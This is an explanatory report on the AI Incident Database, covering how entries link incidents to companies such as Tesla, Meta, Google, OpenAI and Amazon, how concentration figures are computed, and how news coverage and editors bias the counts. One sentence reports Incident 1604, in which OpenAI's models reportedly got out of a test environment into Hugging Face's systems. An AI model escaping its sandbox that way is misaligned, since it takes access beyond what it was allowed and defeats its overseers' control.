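# How concentrated AI Incident Database reports are among large companies, and what the counts mean

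## What the AI Incident Database records and how it links an incident to a company

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a free public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Its entries range from fatal car crashes to invented case law in court filings, and many of them name a company. People who have ranked companies by number of entries find a few large firms at the top: Tesla, Meta (formerly Facebook), Google, OpenAI and Amazon. Interpreting such a ranking requires knowing what an entry is and how a company's name gets into it.

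The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the database. Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher, launched it and is now executive director. Daniel Atherton is lead editor, and the database's *About* page lists only him and McGregor as current incident editors. The founders modeled the database on transport safety records, which let engineers study past failures and avoid repeating them. US law requires the aviation industry to report accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration, and the government also keeps a census of fatal road crashes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) also cites the CVE program, a public catalogue of software security flaws, as a model.

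The AI Incident Database could not adopt aviation's mandatory reporting because no law required AI companies to report incidents when the database started. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, the founders instead built it on incidents that had already appeared in the popular or research press.

The database has grown fast. It held just over 750 incidents in September 2024, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) covered 962 incidents with 4,743 reports. By 21 September 2026, the newest incident on the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was number 1697, and the newest report was number 7977. These numbers are upper limits on the totals, because editors can retire duplicate entries, whose numbers then go out of use.

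### From a court filing to an entry

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how an entry is created. One of its examples is an emergency motion containing AI-generated errors, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a bankruptcy case. Someone who finds an article or court document about such a motion submits it through a web form, with its web address, title, author, dates and full text. The submitter marks it as an incident or as an "issue", the editors' word for a hazard that has not yet led to a harmful event. If the motion already has an entry, the submitter gives its number; otherwise they leave that box blank and an editor considers a new entry.

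The editor then checks five things: whether a specific event took place, whether an AI system can be identified, whether that system helped cause the harm, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether at least one source supports the essentials. To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The harm requirement excludes a lot. For example, a made-up citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft is only a product error, but the same citation in a filed motion qualifies because it burdens the court and the other side.

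Next the editor writes the entry, which has a cautious title in the past tense, a date (here the day of filing), a description of about 500 characters, and four fields for the parties and systems involved. After a last check against the source, the entry goes public. If a judge later sanctions the firm, or fifty newspapers cover the story, the ruling or articles are added to the existing entry and do not count as new incidents.

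### What the fields mean

Under Atherton and McGregor's definition, an incident is an event that allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or came close to doing so, and in which an AI system is implicated. A system is implicated if it played an important part in the chain of events, even if it was not the only or main cause. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it is near harm when a bank clerk stops a customer from paying a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice, but usually not when a robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

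A report is a source document attached to an incident. The difference matters for counting, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 541* makes plain. It concerns *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury suit in which a lawyer relied on ChatGPT for research and the court found that the cases he cited did not exist. The entry has 58 reports, and it is one incident. Its four fields look like this:

| Field | Meaning | In Incident 541 |
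|---|---|---|
| Developer | The person or organization that built, trained, supplied or materially produced the technology | OpenAI |
| Deployer | Whoever selected, operated, implemented, authorized or intentionally used the system in practice | The lawyers Steven A. Schwartz and Peter LoDuca |
| Harmed or nearly harmed party | The person, group, institution, property interest or social system that suffered the harm or nearly did | Schwartz, LoDuca and Roberto Mata, the plaintiff |
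| Implicated system | The products, models, classes of system, platforms or workflows involved | None listed, though the title names ChatGPT |

Every link between a company and an incident is an allegation. Each entry names the parties on a line that begins with "Alleged", and Atherton and McGregor state that the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". Sometimes the parties disagree. In June 2026 a Tesla left the road in Katy, Texas, hit a house and killed a woman who lived there. The driver reportedly told investigators that a driving-assistance system was on. A Tesla vice president reportedly replied that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The AI Incident Database records both accounts in Incident 1552 and lists the entry on Tesla's page, although investigations are still open.

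### Makers, users and bystanders

Incident 541 lists OpenAI as the developer because it built the tool that a lawyer used for his brief in *Mata v. Avianca*. The case therefore counts toward OpenAI's total as a developer but not as a deployer. This link also depends on the lawyer having said which tool he used. When nobody discloses the tool, Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to guess its maker from market share or style, so the developer field names no company. A bad filing made with OpenAI's tool is therefore added to its count only if someone discloses the tool.

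The AI Incident Database sometimes lists the developer, rather than the user, as the deployer. Its *OpenAI* page names the company as both developer and deployer in Incident 1487, which concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Victims' families and attorneys reportedly allege that the accused gunman discussed mass shootings with ChatGPT and that OpenAI failed to escalate the exchanges. OpenAI denies responsibility. The complaint is about how OpenAI ran its service, which may be why the editors treated it differently from a lawyer's careless research.

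*Incident 968* in the AI Incident Database is harder to reconcile with the other entries. It describes the Pravda network, a Moscow-based operation that allegedly flooded the internet with pro-Kremlin falsehoods so that chatbots would repeat them. NewsGuard, which rates news sites for reliability, tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the falsehoods 33 percent of the time. The editors listed You.com, xAI, Perplexity, OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft, Meta, Inflection, Google and Anthropic as developers, and the network, the Russian government and others aligned with them as deployers. One propaganda campaign therefore adds an incident to each of ten companies' counts. Incident 734 covers a similar finding from 2024, also with a figure of 33 percent, but it lists OpenAI and Mistral as deployers as well as developers, even though their products behaved in much the same way.

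Entries for Tesla incidents differ on whether the deployer is Tesla, the driver or both. Joshua Brown died in Florida in 2016 when his Model S, on Autopilot, hit a truck, and the AI Incident Database's *Tesla* page lists Tesla as both developer and deployer (Incident 52). Hans von Ohain died in 2022 in a car that was allegedly using Full Self-Driving on a mountain road, and the editors listed Tesla only as the developer and von Ohain as the deployer (Incident 638). They also listed the driver as the deployer in a crash on city streets that led to a lawsuit (Incident 525). For a drunk man asleep at the wheel on Autopilot, they listed both Tesla and the driver (Incident 67). Either reading is defensible, since the definition of a deployer includes anyone who "operated" or "authorized" a system, but Tesla's deployer count then depends on the editor's reading, regardless of what the car did.

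Some entries on Tesla's page are not complaints about Tesla's AI, so the number of entries is not a count of Tesla's AI incidents. In Incident 920, scammers used apparent deepfakes of Donald Trump, Elon Musk and a bank chief to sell collectible coins that buyers could supposedly trade for cash or Tesla stock, and Tesla is listed among the harmed. In Incident 1347, a human driver made an illegal lane change in a Tesla and ran into the back of an automated shuttle bus in Washington. Tesla is listed as an "implicated system", although the AI system was the shuttle.

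OpenAI's page lists the company among the harmed parties in Incident 955, in which a criminal network allegedly used stolen credentials to generate deepfakes. It also lists OpenAI as harmed in Incident 1604, in which OpenAI's own models reportedly got out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### Bundled crashes and double entries

One entry in the AI Incident Database can cover several events. Incident 20 groups unrelated crashes that happened while Autopilot was on. Its articles cover the first known Autopilot death, the 2018 crash in California that killed the Apple engineer Walter Huang, and several collisions with police cars. One article is mainly about a pedestrian killed by an Uber car. The first two crashes also have their own entries, 52 and 321, so Incident 20 combines some crashes into one entry and duplicates others.

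The AI Incident Database's *Incident 889* groups at least 16 parking-lot collisions into one entry, so a simple count of incidents gives them the same combined weight as a single death. The entry is about Actually Smart Summon, a Tesla feature that lets owners call their car by phone. According to Fortune (2025), however, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's filing shows that only four of the crashes involved that feature, while the other twelve involved an older version, Smart Summon. The entry still describes the investigation as open, but the agency had closed it by April 2026, having found minor property damage and no injuries, according to the OECD's *US Regulator Closes Probe into Tesla's AI Summon Feature After Minor Collisions* (2026).

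Duplicate entries can instead make a company's count too high. Jeremy Banner died on 1 March 2019 when his Tesla Model 3 drove into the underside of a tractor-trailer in Delray Beach, Florida. The AI Incident Database records the crash as *Incident 353*, with four reports, and again as *Incident 230*, whose single article, *Report 1748*, gives the same driver and date. One entry names him as "Jeremy Banner" and the other as "Jeremy Beren Banner". Both list Tesla as developer and deployer, so its count is one too high.

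### Company names, product names and classes

Editors use a single list of entities for all four fields, and it includes much besides companies. Products sometimes appear where a company should be. ChatGPT is listed as a developer in an entry about a Colorado lawyer and as a deployer in another about a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for a dollar. Actually Smart Summon is listed alongside Tesla as a developer of itself. The OpenAI page includes an entity called "none". Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to move products into the systems field and remove empty labels, but they want old entries cleaned up in planned batches, so a count made today still includes uncorrected entries.

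Editors also add classes such as "large language model developers" and "chatbot developers" next to a named company to make similar incidents easier to find. A class does not change the company's own count, but it distorts any share based on the number of names. For example, if an entry lists OpenAI and both classes as developers, OpenAI gets a one-third share even though no other company is involved. When the maker is unknown, editors may list only the class. The developer field for the coin scam in Incident 920 lists developers of deepfake technology and similar classes, so the incident does not count against whichever firm made the tool.

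Meta was called Facebook until 2021, and Incident 968 uses the new name. Atherton and McGregor want editors to merge a company's former name into its current one, but never to merge a company into its product. "Facebook" is both Meta's former name and a current product. A careful count of Meta's incidents includes those under either label and counts an incident with both labels only once. Atherton and McGregor's rule against merging related companies also keeps Waymo's robotaxis separate from Google, though Alphabet owns both, so the person counting has to decide whether to combine them.

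### What anyone who counts has to decide

A total can change a lot depending only on which role is counted, as with ten of the Tesla entries described above (20, 52, 67, 230, 353, 525, 638, 889, 920 and 1347).

| What counts as a link to Tesla | Entries | After merging 230 and 353 |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla appears in any field | 10 | 9 |
| Tesla is a developer | 8 | 7 |
| Tesla is a deployer | 6 | 5 |

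These ten are awkward cases, and the gap is probably smaller across all of Tesla's entries. But a figure for "incidents linked to Tesla" means little unless its author states which role Tesla was counted in.

Incidents with several companies matter most for the top-five share, the percentage of incidents linked to the five most frequently named companies. Write *A*₁ to *A*₅ for the sets of incidents linked to each of the five and *N* for the number of incidents under study. The share is then

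|*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂ ∪ *A*₃ ∪ *A*₄ ∪ *A*₅| / *N*

which counts each incident once, however many of the five it names. Adding up the five companies' separate totals and dividing by *N* gives a higher figure whenever they share an incident. If the five are Tesla, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, Incident 968 adds three to that sum and only one to the correct numerator. One could also split an incident among its companies, so that each of the ten in Incident 968 gets a tenth, but that answers a different question, about how to divide up the links.

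*N* must also be defined. It can include every incident in the database or only those that name a company. If harmed parties do not count, the second choice excludes cases like the coin scam, which raises the share. Finally, a count needs a date. Atherton and McGregor warn that a company's total can change when editors merge two names or correct old fields, even if no new incident has occurred.

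## How many incidents are linked to each large company

In counts made from the AIID alone, no company is linked to as many as 10 percent of incidents. The top five companies together are linked to between about a fifth and a little over a third, depending mostly on whether the count includes developers. A November 2026 study puts the share of five companies at 76 percent, but it counts only incidents that involve a company registered with the US securities regulator.

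### Three counts from the AIID

Surfshark, which sells VPN services, published an early ranking in *A third of all AI incidents since 2010 linked to 5 companies* (2023). It used the AIID as of 16 June 2023 and counted incidents dated 2010 or later in which a company was a developer or deployer, excluding those in which it was only a victim. Facebook came first with 48 incidents, or 9 percent of the total, and the top five companies together had over 35 percent.

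Those percentages imply a total of roughly 505 to 525 incidents. The five separate counts add up to 184. If Surfshark counted shared incidents once, as its wording suggests, that sum can include only about seven double counts.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, used a narrower rule. They wanted to find gaps in incident reporting and see which industries the incidents came from. The AIID has no field for industry, so they listed the most frequent deployers instead. Their data date from 5 May 2024, when the database held 657 incidents.

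| Company | Surfshark, June 2023 (developer or deployer) | Agarwal and Nene, May 2024 (deployer only) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 48 | 36 | −12 |
| Tesla | 40 | 39 | −1 |
| OpenAI | 39 | 20 | −19 |
| Google | 33 | 28 | −5 |
| Amazon | 24 | 21 | −3 |
| Sum | 184 | 144 | −40 |

Cruise, the robotaxi company, came next in 2024 with 12 incidents. The top-five share for that year was 144/657, or about 22 percent. It would be slightly lower if some incidents list two of the five as deployers.

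All five numbers fell between the two counts, OpenAI's by half, even though the database grew by about a quarter. OpenAI's number fell because a deployer count leaves out cases in which somebody else used its model, such as *Mata v. Avianca*, not because it had fewer incidents in 2024 than in 2023. Another such case is Incident 449, where the AI Incident Database lists the startup Koko as the deployer. Koko allegedly misled research participants about its use of OpenAI's GPT-3 in mental health support. Tesla lost only one incident, which makes sense if editors usually treat the carmaker as the deployer of its own driving software.

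Facebook's drop of 12 is harder to explain this way, because Facebook mostly runs its own systems. Part of the drop may be due to incidents being listed under Meta's name. Agarwal and Nene's row is labelled "facebook", but a test copy of the AI Incident Database's website also has a page titled *Meta Platforms*. That page includes Incident 416, about job ads that Facebook's algorithm allegedly steered toward younger men, which Surfshark had cited as a Facebook case. It is unclear how much of the drop this explains.

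A third count, in *From Incidents to Insights* (March 2025), used the broader rule again. It found that 35 percent of 962 incidents, or about 337, named a "Big Tech" company as developer or deployer. Its list of 16 names covers only about a dozen companies because several names, such as Google, YouTube and Alphabet, refer to the same company. Besides Surfshark's five, the list includes Microsoft, Apple, Twitter, TikTok's owner ByteDance and three Chinese firms.

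This is the most useful comparison with 2023 because the rule is nearly the same. Surfshark's five companies had over 35 percent of incidents, and less than two years later a dozen companies together had about 35 percent. The original five must have lost share unless the other seven had almost no incidents. Some of the loss could come from names missing from the list, such as Instagram and Waymo, but those names would need to have many incidents to explain all of it.

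In about 68 percent of the Big Tech incidents, the developer and the deployer were the same organization. (*From Incidents to Insights* could be read another way, but only this reading fits its count of 174 such incidents in which users were harmed.) If incidents were counted by deployer alone, most large companies would therefore have only a minority of their incidents removed, with OpenAI the exception.

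### When nobody knows who made the system

In Agarwal and Nene's table, "unknown" was the fourth most frequent deployer, with 23 incidents, ahead of Amazon. The AI Incident Database treats "unknown" like any other entity. Its *Unknown* page lists "unknown" as both developer and deployer in Incident 35, in which a computer program allegedly fired a man and locked him out of his workplace.

In the March 2025 data, about 90 incidents (9.4 percent) had no known developer or deployer. Four-fifths of these involved deepfakes. In one, an anonymous caller cloned a son's voice and asked his parents in Canada to pay legal fees.

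Unknown developers are more common than that 9.4 percent suggests, because an incident can have a known deployer but an unknown developer. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Alleged Developers*, an undated page of statistics drawn from the AIID, reports that almost half of incidents have an unknown developer. It lists OpenAI at 14 percent and Meta at 10 percent, the two highest shares. These are shares of incidents since 2015 whose developer was one of the ten most frequently reported, not of the whole database.

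It seems likelier that one of those ten is "unknown", and makes up about half of the base by itself, than that all ten are companies. OpenAI and Meta account for 24 percent, so eight other companies would have to average 9.5 percent each. None of them can have more than Meta's 10 percent, so the company in tenth place would be close behind the one in second. That would be odd, because in Surfshark's ranking the fifth company had only half as many incidents as the first.

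Either way, OpenAI developed the system in fewer than 14 percent of all incidents. If the percentages are calculated only from incidents with a known developer, OpenAI's share of all incidents is about 7 percent at most. The percentages are probably also out of date. The current version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* covers 1,600 incidents. The Initiative asks readers to treat its patterns as indicative because reporting is voluntary and nobody has yet finished systematically validating the classifications.

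### Nine thousand incidents from three databases

The AIID is one of several AI incident collections and is far from the largest. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives counts of 1,460 incidents for the AIID and 9,218 for the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which groups news reports into events.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AIID and the OECD's monitor with a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository. After removing duplicates and events without harm, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. More than two-thirds of these (6,129) came only from the OECD's monitor, and the other 2,872 came from the AIID and the AIAAIC combined.

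Their question was whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm that later occurred. That required companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it shrank the data considerably:

- 9,001 incidents in the merged collection
- 2,230 that involve at least one SEC-registered company
- 1,901 for which the company had filed reports both before and after the incident

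Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76 percent of the last group, or about 1,445 incidents. Amazon has 150. Roughly 140 other companies account for the remaining 24 percent, an average of about three incidents each.

The 76 percent covers only SEC-registered companies. The same 1,445 incidents are 16 percent of the 9,001 in the whole collection. Some of the 329 incidents dropped in the last step may also belong to the five companies, and if all of them did, the share would be just under 20 percent. The actual share is probably closer to 16 percent, because 144 of the 329 involve companies that had not yet filed an annual report, and the five have been filing for years.

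OpenAI also belongs in the top five. Allmendinger and colleagues linked it to more incidents than any SEC registrant except Alphabet, but it is missing from the 1,901 because it was not a registrant. Replacing the smallest of the five with OpenAI would raise the top five's share of all 9,001 incidents, though the paper does not give OpenAI's number.

Allmendinger and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the underlying articles and identify who provided and who deployed each system, without relying on the AIID's labels. They counted subsidiaries and brands toward the parent company. When they reported results by company, they split each incident equally among its deployers, or among its providers if it had no deployer. They didn't count private users as deployers, so they assigned a Tesla crash with a private owner driving to Tesla.

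A second model checked a sample. Agreement was high for providers, with a kappa of 0.86 to 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and lower for deployers, at 0.66 to 0.84. Human editors also have trouble identifying deployers, as the Tesla entries show.

### Measuring concentration

A top-five share takes no account of how incidents are spread within the five or among everyone else. Economists who study market concentration often use the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares of all participants:

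*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

If one company accounted for every incident, *H* would be 1. With five companies that had equal shares it would be 0.2, and with a hundred it would be 0.01. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones.

For the six companies in Agarwal and Nene's table, the calculation is

(39² + 36² + 28² + 21² + 20² + 12²) / 657² = 4,586 / 431,649 ≈ 0.011

The other 501 incidents belong to deployers whose individual counts the table does not give. Cruise was last on the list with 12, so none of these deployers, apart from "unknown", can have more than 12. *H* is then between about 0.012, if each of the 501 incidents had a different deployer, and about 0.025, if about 41 deployers had 12 incidents each and one had nine. (Both figures assume one deployer per incident, and counting "unknown" as a single deployer barely changes them.) The AIID of 2024 was therefore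 about as concentrated as a list of 40 to 85 equally frequent deployers, which is not very concentrated.

In the 2026 study, the top five SEC-registered companies account for 76 percent of the incidents linked to SEC-registered companies. They therefore contribute at least 0.116 to the concentration index, which is the value if they split that share equally. Dividing the same incident counts by all 9,001 incidents, instead of only those linked to SEC-registered companies, lowers this minimum to 0.005.

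### Where the other incidents are

Tesla led the 2024 table with 6 percent. That was enough to lead because the rest of the list is very long, and much of it is people and organizations that appear only once or twice.

Many AIID incidents involve fraud. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, incidents involving malicious actors are the largest category in the database, most of those are scams and targeted manipulation, and the AI systems involved are most often used to make deepfake videos. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, described impersonation for profit as the largest and most repetitive thread among the 108 incident IDs added from November 2025 through January 2026. The deployer in these cases is typically an unidentified scammer.

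Misuse and malicious actors account for 43 percent of the 9,001 incidents in the merged collection but only 8 percent of the 1,901 tied to SEC-registered companies. Of the 3,828 misuse incidents, 1,706 have no named provider or deployer. Those 1,706 make up 19 percent of the collection, which is about the largest share the five big registrants could have.

Governments are also part of the long tail. *From Incidents to Insights* has a category for incidents in which a government body deployed somebody else's system and members of the public were harmed. The paper's percentages imply roughly 90 such incidents, a third of them involving police. That is about twice the 41 Tesla crashes in the same data, but the incidents are spread over so many agencies that none ranks near the top.

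Even a long list of AI companies leaves out most incidents. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI vendors handle reports of security flaws, narrowed 1,130 AIID incidents to 320 (28 percent) that it could link to 47 vendors. The study also removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, so the vendors' real share may be somewhat higher.

### How the leaders changed from 2023 to 2026

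Facebook had the most linked incidents in June 2023, Tesla in May 2024 and Alphabet in the merged data of September 2026. OpenAI ranked third, then fifth, then second. Treating these changes as a trend would be misleading because the counting rule changed each time.

OpenAI's rise looks like the most real change. Surfshark found one OpenAI incident in 2016, none in the next two years, and a steep increase in 2023. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reported a dramatic increase in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and Allmendinger and colleagues ranked OpenAI second, behind Alphabet. The three sources agree even though they used different counting rules and drew on two different collections. OpenAI's fifth place in 2024 is the exception, and the deployer rule explains it.

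Tesla's move past Facebook in 2024 probably means little. Tesla's count barely changed, while Facebook's fell by a quarter even though the database grew. The narrower rule and the split between Facebook and Meta are the first explanations to check.

Alphabet ranks first partly because of how companies were counted and partly because it had many recent incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues combined brands and subsidiaries, so YouTube counts toward Alphabet, and under that rule so does Waymo, while Surfshark listed only Google. The OECD's news-based material may also favor different companies than the AIID's editors do. Alphabet was involved in at least 165 of the 378 system failures from 2024 to 2026 in the SEC-registered set. System failures here include false answers, unreliable behavior and security holes, which are common complaints about chatbots and AI search results.

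Facebook and Tesla may account for a smaller share of incidents than before without having fewer of them. Surfshark found that Facebook's yearly count peaked at 13 in 2020 and that Tesla's stayed at around seven from 2016 on. The AIID now grows much faster than that, with 148 new incident numbers reported for May through July 2026 in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). At seven incidents a year, Tesla would account for about two of those.

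A current ranking from the AIID would settle some of this. More than half of the incidents now in the database were added after Agarwal and Nene made their table. The database's company pages show only a few incidents for each role and no totals, but anyone can count incidents using the weekly data snapshots the AIID publishes.

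## How news coverage and editors shape the counts

A fresh count from the latest snapshot would still include only the events that reached the AIID, and some events are much likelier than others to get there. The resulting distortion is called selection bias. To become an entry, a harm normally has to pass five steps: someone notices it, someone links it to an AI system, a journalist covers it, someone submits the article, and an editor accepts it. (A court filing or press release can take the place of the article.)

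### A model of what gets in

Suppose a company is involved in *H* harmful events, and each has a probability *p* of passing all five steps. The expected number of recorded incidents is then

*R* = *H* × *p*, where *p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

Each factor is the chance of passing one step for an event that has passed the steps before it.

Suppose firm A has 100 harmful events and the database records 20 percent of them, while firm B has 400 and the database records 2 percent. It then holds 20 incidents for A and 8 for B, so A has 71 percent of the records but 20 percent of the events.

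This error occurs when one company's events are more likely to enter the database than another's. Missing most events does not cause it by itself. If only 2 percent of A's events got in, the same rate as B's, A would have 2 records to B's 8, and its share would be correct. Small differences between companies at each step grow quickly because the probabilities multiply. If A's events are 1.6 times as likely as B's to pass each of the five steps, they are more than ten times as likely to pass all five.

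The same arithmetic shows that close rankings mean very little, because a small bias at each step can produce them. In Agarwal and Nene's count of deployers, Tesla had 39 incidents and Google had 28. If Tesla's events were 7 percent more likely than Google's to pass each step, the two companies would have had about the same number of events. For bias alone to produce Tesla's lead over Cruise, 39 to 12, the advantage would have to be about 27 percent at each step.

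*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a harsher test for incident data, using bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski. The paper applies them to harm rates, but the reasoning also works for a company's share of incidents. If the recorded share is *s* and a fraction *ρ* of all events is missing, the true share lies between

*s*(1 − *ρ*) and *s*(1 − *ρ*) + *ρ*

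The lower value assumes that none of the missing events involve the company, and the upper value assumes that all of them do. For the 2024 top-five share of 22 percent, the range is 11 to 61 percent if half of all events are missing, and 2 to 92 percent if nine-tenths are. Nobody knows *ρ*, so narrowing the range requires evidence about which events are missing.

### Noticing a harm and linking it to AI

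*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, drew on the AIID, the AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. It warns that such collections favor acute, alarming and legally visible events. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single reportable event. This bias probably raises Tesla's count relative to those of Meta and Google, because a car crash, with its wreck and police record, is easier to document than a recommendation algorithm's gradual changes to what people see.

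Individual chatbot errors are also easy to miss. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* points out that even a low rate of false answers can affect thousands of people when a product has millions of users. Some of this harm reaches the AIID through entries that cover many cases at once. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* used a language model to find entries about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found 12 for 2025 and estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Six were individual cases, and most of the total presumably comes from three broad entries, one of which draws on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

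An incident's link to AI can take years to emerge. In October 2024 a man stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zurich. The AI Incident Database listed the attack among its newest entries in September 2026, when a Swiss newspaper reported on an indictment that described how he had used ChatGPT in planning it. Without the criminal investigation, the database would probably never have included the stabbing in OpenAI's count.

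People may also say "ChatGPT" when they mean any chatbot, which would raise OpenAI's count and lower its competitors' counts. The editors' rule against guessing a system's maker doesn't prevent this error if a reporter names the wrong product. How often that happens is unknown.

### What journalists choose to cover

Three university students, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), analyzed the AIID's news sources in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, published on the AIID's blog. They used a language model to convert each report into numbers, then assigned topics and grouped similar reports. Robots and self-driving cars formed some of the largest clusters from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of robots then fell sharply while coverage of cars kept growing. By 2019, attention had shifted toward systems with broad social effects, such as predictive policing. Reports about ChatGPT and other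 generative AI surged in 2023.

The students attributed the decline in robot stories to a change in journalists' interests. That is plausible, but their method can't rule out that robots caused less trouble. They also grouped reports rather than incidents, so an incident with 58 reports counts 58 times as much as an incident with one.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a 2026 working paper, sorts material from the OECD's monitor into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and some an intermittent one. A theme's share can shrink even while its number of incidents rises.

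A conference talk on the same monitor, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), reported that the number of incidents is growing but is stable relative to all AI-related news events. That stable ratio could mean either that harm is growing in step with AI use or that more reporters are finding harm that was already there.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, describes two opposing effects on the AIID: public attention brings in more reports, but individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. Underreporting is probably by far the larger effect, according to the paper. If so, a mistake by a new chatbot may make the news when a similar mistake by an older product would not. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* states that misinformation may be overrepresented because the people who spread it want attention.

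Coverage also varies by country and by politics. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pick out the negative effects of AI and sort them into seven categories. These are the shares of each country's articles that covered the three categories with the widest gaps:

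| Type of risk | Highest share | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | South Africa, 44.6% | Israel, 25.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | Israel, 25.9% | India, 15.5% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Australia, 38.6% | United States, 31.1% |

Among US outlets, those on the right were the most likely to cover malicious use, which appeared in 43.1 percent of their articles, compared with 36.2 percent on the left. They also had the highest share of articles on discrimination and toxic content, but often covered different problems under that heading. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed the founding fathers as people of color, while left-leaning ones reported the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. The first story implicates Google, while the second implicates a police force and its supplier,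 so the outlets a submitter reads can affect which companies have incidents recorded against them.

However, Allaham and colleagues did not count incidents or companies, and the differences between countries may partly reflect real differences in harm. They also had to leave out paywalled articles, which limits the comparison with the AIID, where The New York Times is a leading source.

### Who sends the articles in

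In Agarwal and Nene's data from May 2024, seven submitters supplied 462 incidents, or just over 70 percent. Atherton, the lead editor, submitted 149 of them. The seven are five named people, the AIAAIC and "Anonymous", which could be any number of people. *From Incidents to Insights* found that the top submitters were current or former editors and that most other people had submitted only one report. The same few people therefore do much of the submitting and accepting, so if they overlook a kind of incident, editorial review is unlikely to catch the omission.

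Agarwal and Nene warn that the politics, gender or nationality of submitters and reviewers could bias the collection, but do not measure this effect. The counts also depend on how much time people have to collect reports. Chen and colleagues attribute a drop in reports in 2022 to limited data collection rather than a real decline in incidents.

The news sources are much more varied than the submitters. The Guardian led in 2024 with 143 reports, followed by The Verge (95), The New York Times (94), The Washington Post (71), Wired (69), Vice (54), and Reuters and the BBC (53 each). These eight supplied roughly a fifth of all reports, and the rest came from well over a thousand other websites. But all eight are American or British, and The Verge and Wired follow the big technology companies closely because they specialize in technology.

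The mix of sources may have changed since 2024. In September 2026, the five newest entries on the AI Incident Database's home page came from a California district attorney, television stations in Florida and Kansas, Australia's ABC and a Swiss newspaper. None of these was among the top eight sources in 2024, though five entries are too few to establish a trend. Anyone can update the 2024 figures using the leaderboard of submitters and the chart of source websites linked from the database's *Apps and Summaries* page.

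Two of those five entries involve police officers who used Flock Safety license-plate readers to track women. One followed a recent guilty plea. The other relies on a Kansas television story from October 2022, which someone submitted almost four years later, within days of the first entry. Someone seems to have been collecting similar cases. If so, part of the increase in Flock Safety's count came from a search through old news.

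### Languages and countries

The AIID has no field for country, but the AIAAIC does. In Agarwal and Nene's data, 424 of the 905 incidents (47 percent) were in the United States and 21 were in India. Some of that gap is probably real, since many AI companies are American and release their products at home first. But India has far more people, and a gap of twenty to one is hard to explain without unequal coverage.

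The OECD's monitor does not solve this problem, because its news feed processes English-language articles, more than 150,000 a day according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*. A chatbot failure reported only in the Chinese or Brazilian press is therefore less likely to enter either collection. The AIID can include reports in other languages, as the Swiss entry shows, but someone has to find and submit them. As a result, Chinese companies' counts are probably too low and the top-five share too high.

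### Why fame can raise or lower a count

Allmendinger and colleagues warn that media-based databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. They state this as a limitation of their study and did not measure it, but it is plausible because a scam on Facebook makes a more attractive story than one on a little-known site.

The OECD's method may also produce extra entries for famous companies. Its monitor gathers articles for up to four days after an event, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says later articles are likely to become a separate event. The system groups similar events, which should catch some of these duplicates, but a lawsuit that keeps a famous company in the news for months has more chances to produce them than a one-day local story.

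Fame can also lower a company's count, because journalists and regulators report its similar failures together, as with Tesla's parking-lot collisions. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* explains that such reports often lack the details editors would need to separate the crashes.

Failures that only the company can see may never be counted. In September, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Scoop*, that leading AI companies were examining tens of thousands of security incidents, many of them not public and most not known to have caused real-world harm.

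Companies rarely volunteer information about AI incidents to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against securities filings and found that companies had reported only 33 of them, or 1.7 percent. This excludes blog posts and press statements. *From Incidents to Insights* used a broader measure, counting any official public response that AIID editors had tagged, and found one for only 48 of 962 incidents. Both studies started from incidents that were already public, so neither shows how many are known only inside companies.

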